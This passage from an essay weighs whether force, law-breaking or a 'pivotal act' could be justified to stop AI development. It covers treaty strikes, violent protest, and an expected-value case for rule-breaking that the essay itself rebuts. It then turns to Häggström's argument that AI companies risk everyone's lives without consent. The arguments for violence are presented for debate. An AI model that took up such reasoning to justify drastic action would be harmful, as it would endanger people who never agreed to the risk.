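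*You can't trust violence*, by an advocate who had warned AI companies about Sam Kirchner, also says it is hard to think of a more legitimate use of force than a government preventing everyone's death. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Under the UN Charter, treaty members could not lawfully bomb a country outside the treaty unless they were defending themselves or had the Security Council's permission. China and the United States could support a resolution if both were frightened enough, but Russia, Britain or France could still veto it. Without a resolution, the strike would be closer to the preventive war that Eisenhower rejected than to police work.

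Readers also questioned whether states are the only legitimate users of force. One pointed to Parliament's war against Charles I, and others to the American Revolution. Another reader had reviewed research on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. A critic objected that successful violent groups often hide or excuse their violence, and that few researchers want to publish evidence in favor of violence. Even if the critic is right, a revolution in one country is a poor model for stopping AI in every country.

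Yudkowsky's argument that violence would be futile does not rule out violence that would succeed. Burning every GPU would be unlawful force on a huge scale, and he once discussed it because he thought it could work. His argument about corrupted hardware applies better to this case, because someone with the power to carry out such an act has the most reason to distrust their own judgment.

### When everything is at stake

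Defenders of rule-breaking have a good reply to all this. People developed rules against lying, theft and killing in a world where their mistakes didn't wipe out humanity. Lost trust and bad precedents matter only if someone is alive afterward. If following a rule would lead to extinction, it makes no sense to follow it for its usual benefits.

An imminent danger can justify breaking a rule even when the person breaking it is probably wrong, provided a mistake would do limited damage. Suppose someone is right only 15% of the time when they think they should break a rule. If breaking a promise would prevent extinction in those cases and end a few careers in the others, they should break it, because a 15% chance of saving everyone is worth far more than those careers.

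The reply fails for many of the most drastic steps, because they could themselves cause a catastrophe. A strike could start a nuclear war, and a company that rushed out an untested AI to stop a rival could lose control of it. Suppose a step lowers the chance of extinction by ten percentage points if the person has judged correctly and raises it by two if they haven't. If they have a 15% chance of being right, the expected reduction is 1.5 points and the expected increase is 1.7, so the step makes extinction slightly more likely. Treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help, because acting and not acting both risk extinction.

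Breaking a rule to prevent extinction can sometimes be justified, but anyone who wants to do so needs better evidence than their own conviction. They could ask people who don't share their timeline, or choose a step that others can reverse. Activists who break the law openly and accept the punishment, as Kaufmyn did, also give others some reason to think they are not acting for personal gain.

### Risking everyone's lives without asking

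AI companies may be breaking a moral rule even when they obey every law. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers should obviously refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas the leaders of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Advanced AI could bring far greater benefits than saving five minutes, but it could also kill far more people, and nobody knows the probability.

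Häggström accepts some risk, since demanding none would rule out even crossing the street. But even a one in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 deaths on average. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, 35 releases would be more likely than not to cause extinction. He puts the current risk at 10% or more and thinks developers should have to prove that it is small.

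Patients can refuse a risky medical treatment, but if everyone could veto a risky technology, almost no large project would go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto isn't really informed consent. Häggström therefore wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. When he wrote in August 2025, he thought AI risk was not a central election issue and voters did not understand it.

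If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could save many people, delaying it also puts people at risk without their consent. But he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, and a surgeon would need the patient's permission even when waiting is dangerous. A company can also argue that a rival will impose the same risk anyway. If so, the company may add less harm, but it still lacks the consent of the people it puts at risk.

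Voting would not fully solve the problem of consent either, because American voters are at most about 4% of the people at risk and cannot consent for everyone else. The same objection applies to using force against AI. People who might die in a war over a data center have not agreed to that risk, and nobody has voted for a pivotal act that might kill a billion people.

Short timelines also leave little time to seek public approval. If AGI is three years away, the November 2028 presidential election will be the last before it arrives, but Congress could vote on limits well before then.
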